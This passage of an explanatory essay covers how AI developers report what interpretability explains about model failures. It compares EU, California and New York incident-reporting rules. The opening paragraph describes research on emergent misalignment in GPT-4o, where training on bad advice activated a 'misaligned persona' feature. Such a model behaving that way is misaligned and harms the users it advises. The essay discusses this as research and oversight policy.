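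Related work at OpenAI shows why reporting a remainder is useful. The company had earlier found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o by looking at latents that became more active after training on bad advice. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents that became less active. Several of these represented helpful assistants and also causally affected the model's behavior. The first search had found part of what pushed the model toward misalignment, but it was not designed to find features that had stopped holding misalignment back. If the first account had included the share of misalignment left after suppressing the persona features, readers would have known how much there was still to find.

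### What the law requires

None of the main reporting rules for advanced AI models in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to state how much of a failure its explanation covers, and only the European rules call for the company to report a cause.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What the report must contain about causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events at first, and a root cause analysis by the final report |
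| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Nothing specific |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Nothing specific |

The European provisions are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for such models on August 2, 2026, according to the schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

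The code requires a root cause analysis to describe the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any failures of safeguards. A developer could satisfy this without looking inside the model. The refund error is almost certainly not serious enough to report, but if it were, the archived policy in the prompt would be an obvious factor to name. The refund heads would also qualify as a factor, although the term "root cause" may lead developers to make a stronger claim about them.

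The code requires developers to record which of the listed information they don't yet have, which is the closest it comes to requiring them to report what remains unexplained. A developer that had explained 90 of 200 failures could reasonably record the other 110 there, but the code does not require a count. Its glossary mentions large samples, statistical significance and control of confounding variables only as ways to show that a model evaluation is sound. Applying the same standard to root cause analyses would extend the code modestly.

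The code's timetable gives developers time for slow experiments, since the analysis isn't due in the initial report. Developers update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal suggests that the Commission's reporting template should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Any percentage in an early report should carry a date and the word "provisional", or someone may later quote it as the conclusion.

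In the code's recitals, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories also accept that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before they learn of it, and that they therefore need to keep records in advance. For a circuit analysis, those records would have to include everything an engineer needs to rerun the failure.

The two American laws require much less. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four. Neither list includes the incident's cause, though a developer may volunteer one in the statement.

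California's law covers only extreme incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that overstates the percentage of such an incident that a circuit accounts for might break that rule, though the law does not mention explanations of this kind.

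California and New York both let developers amend a report when they learn more, but the reporting sections do not require them to. If a company reported that a circuit explained a failure and later found that most of the failures still occurred with the circuit removed, it could leave the original report unchanged. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. The public will get anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.
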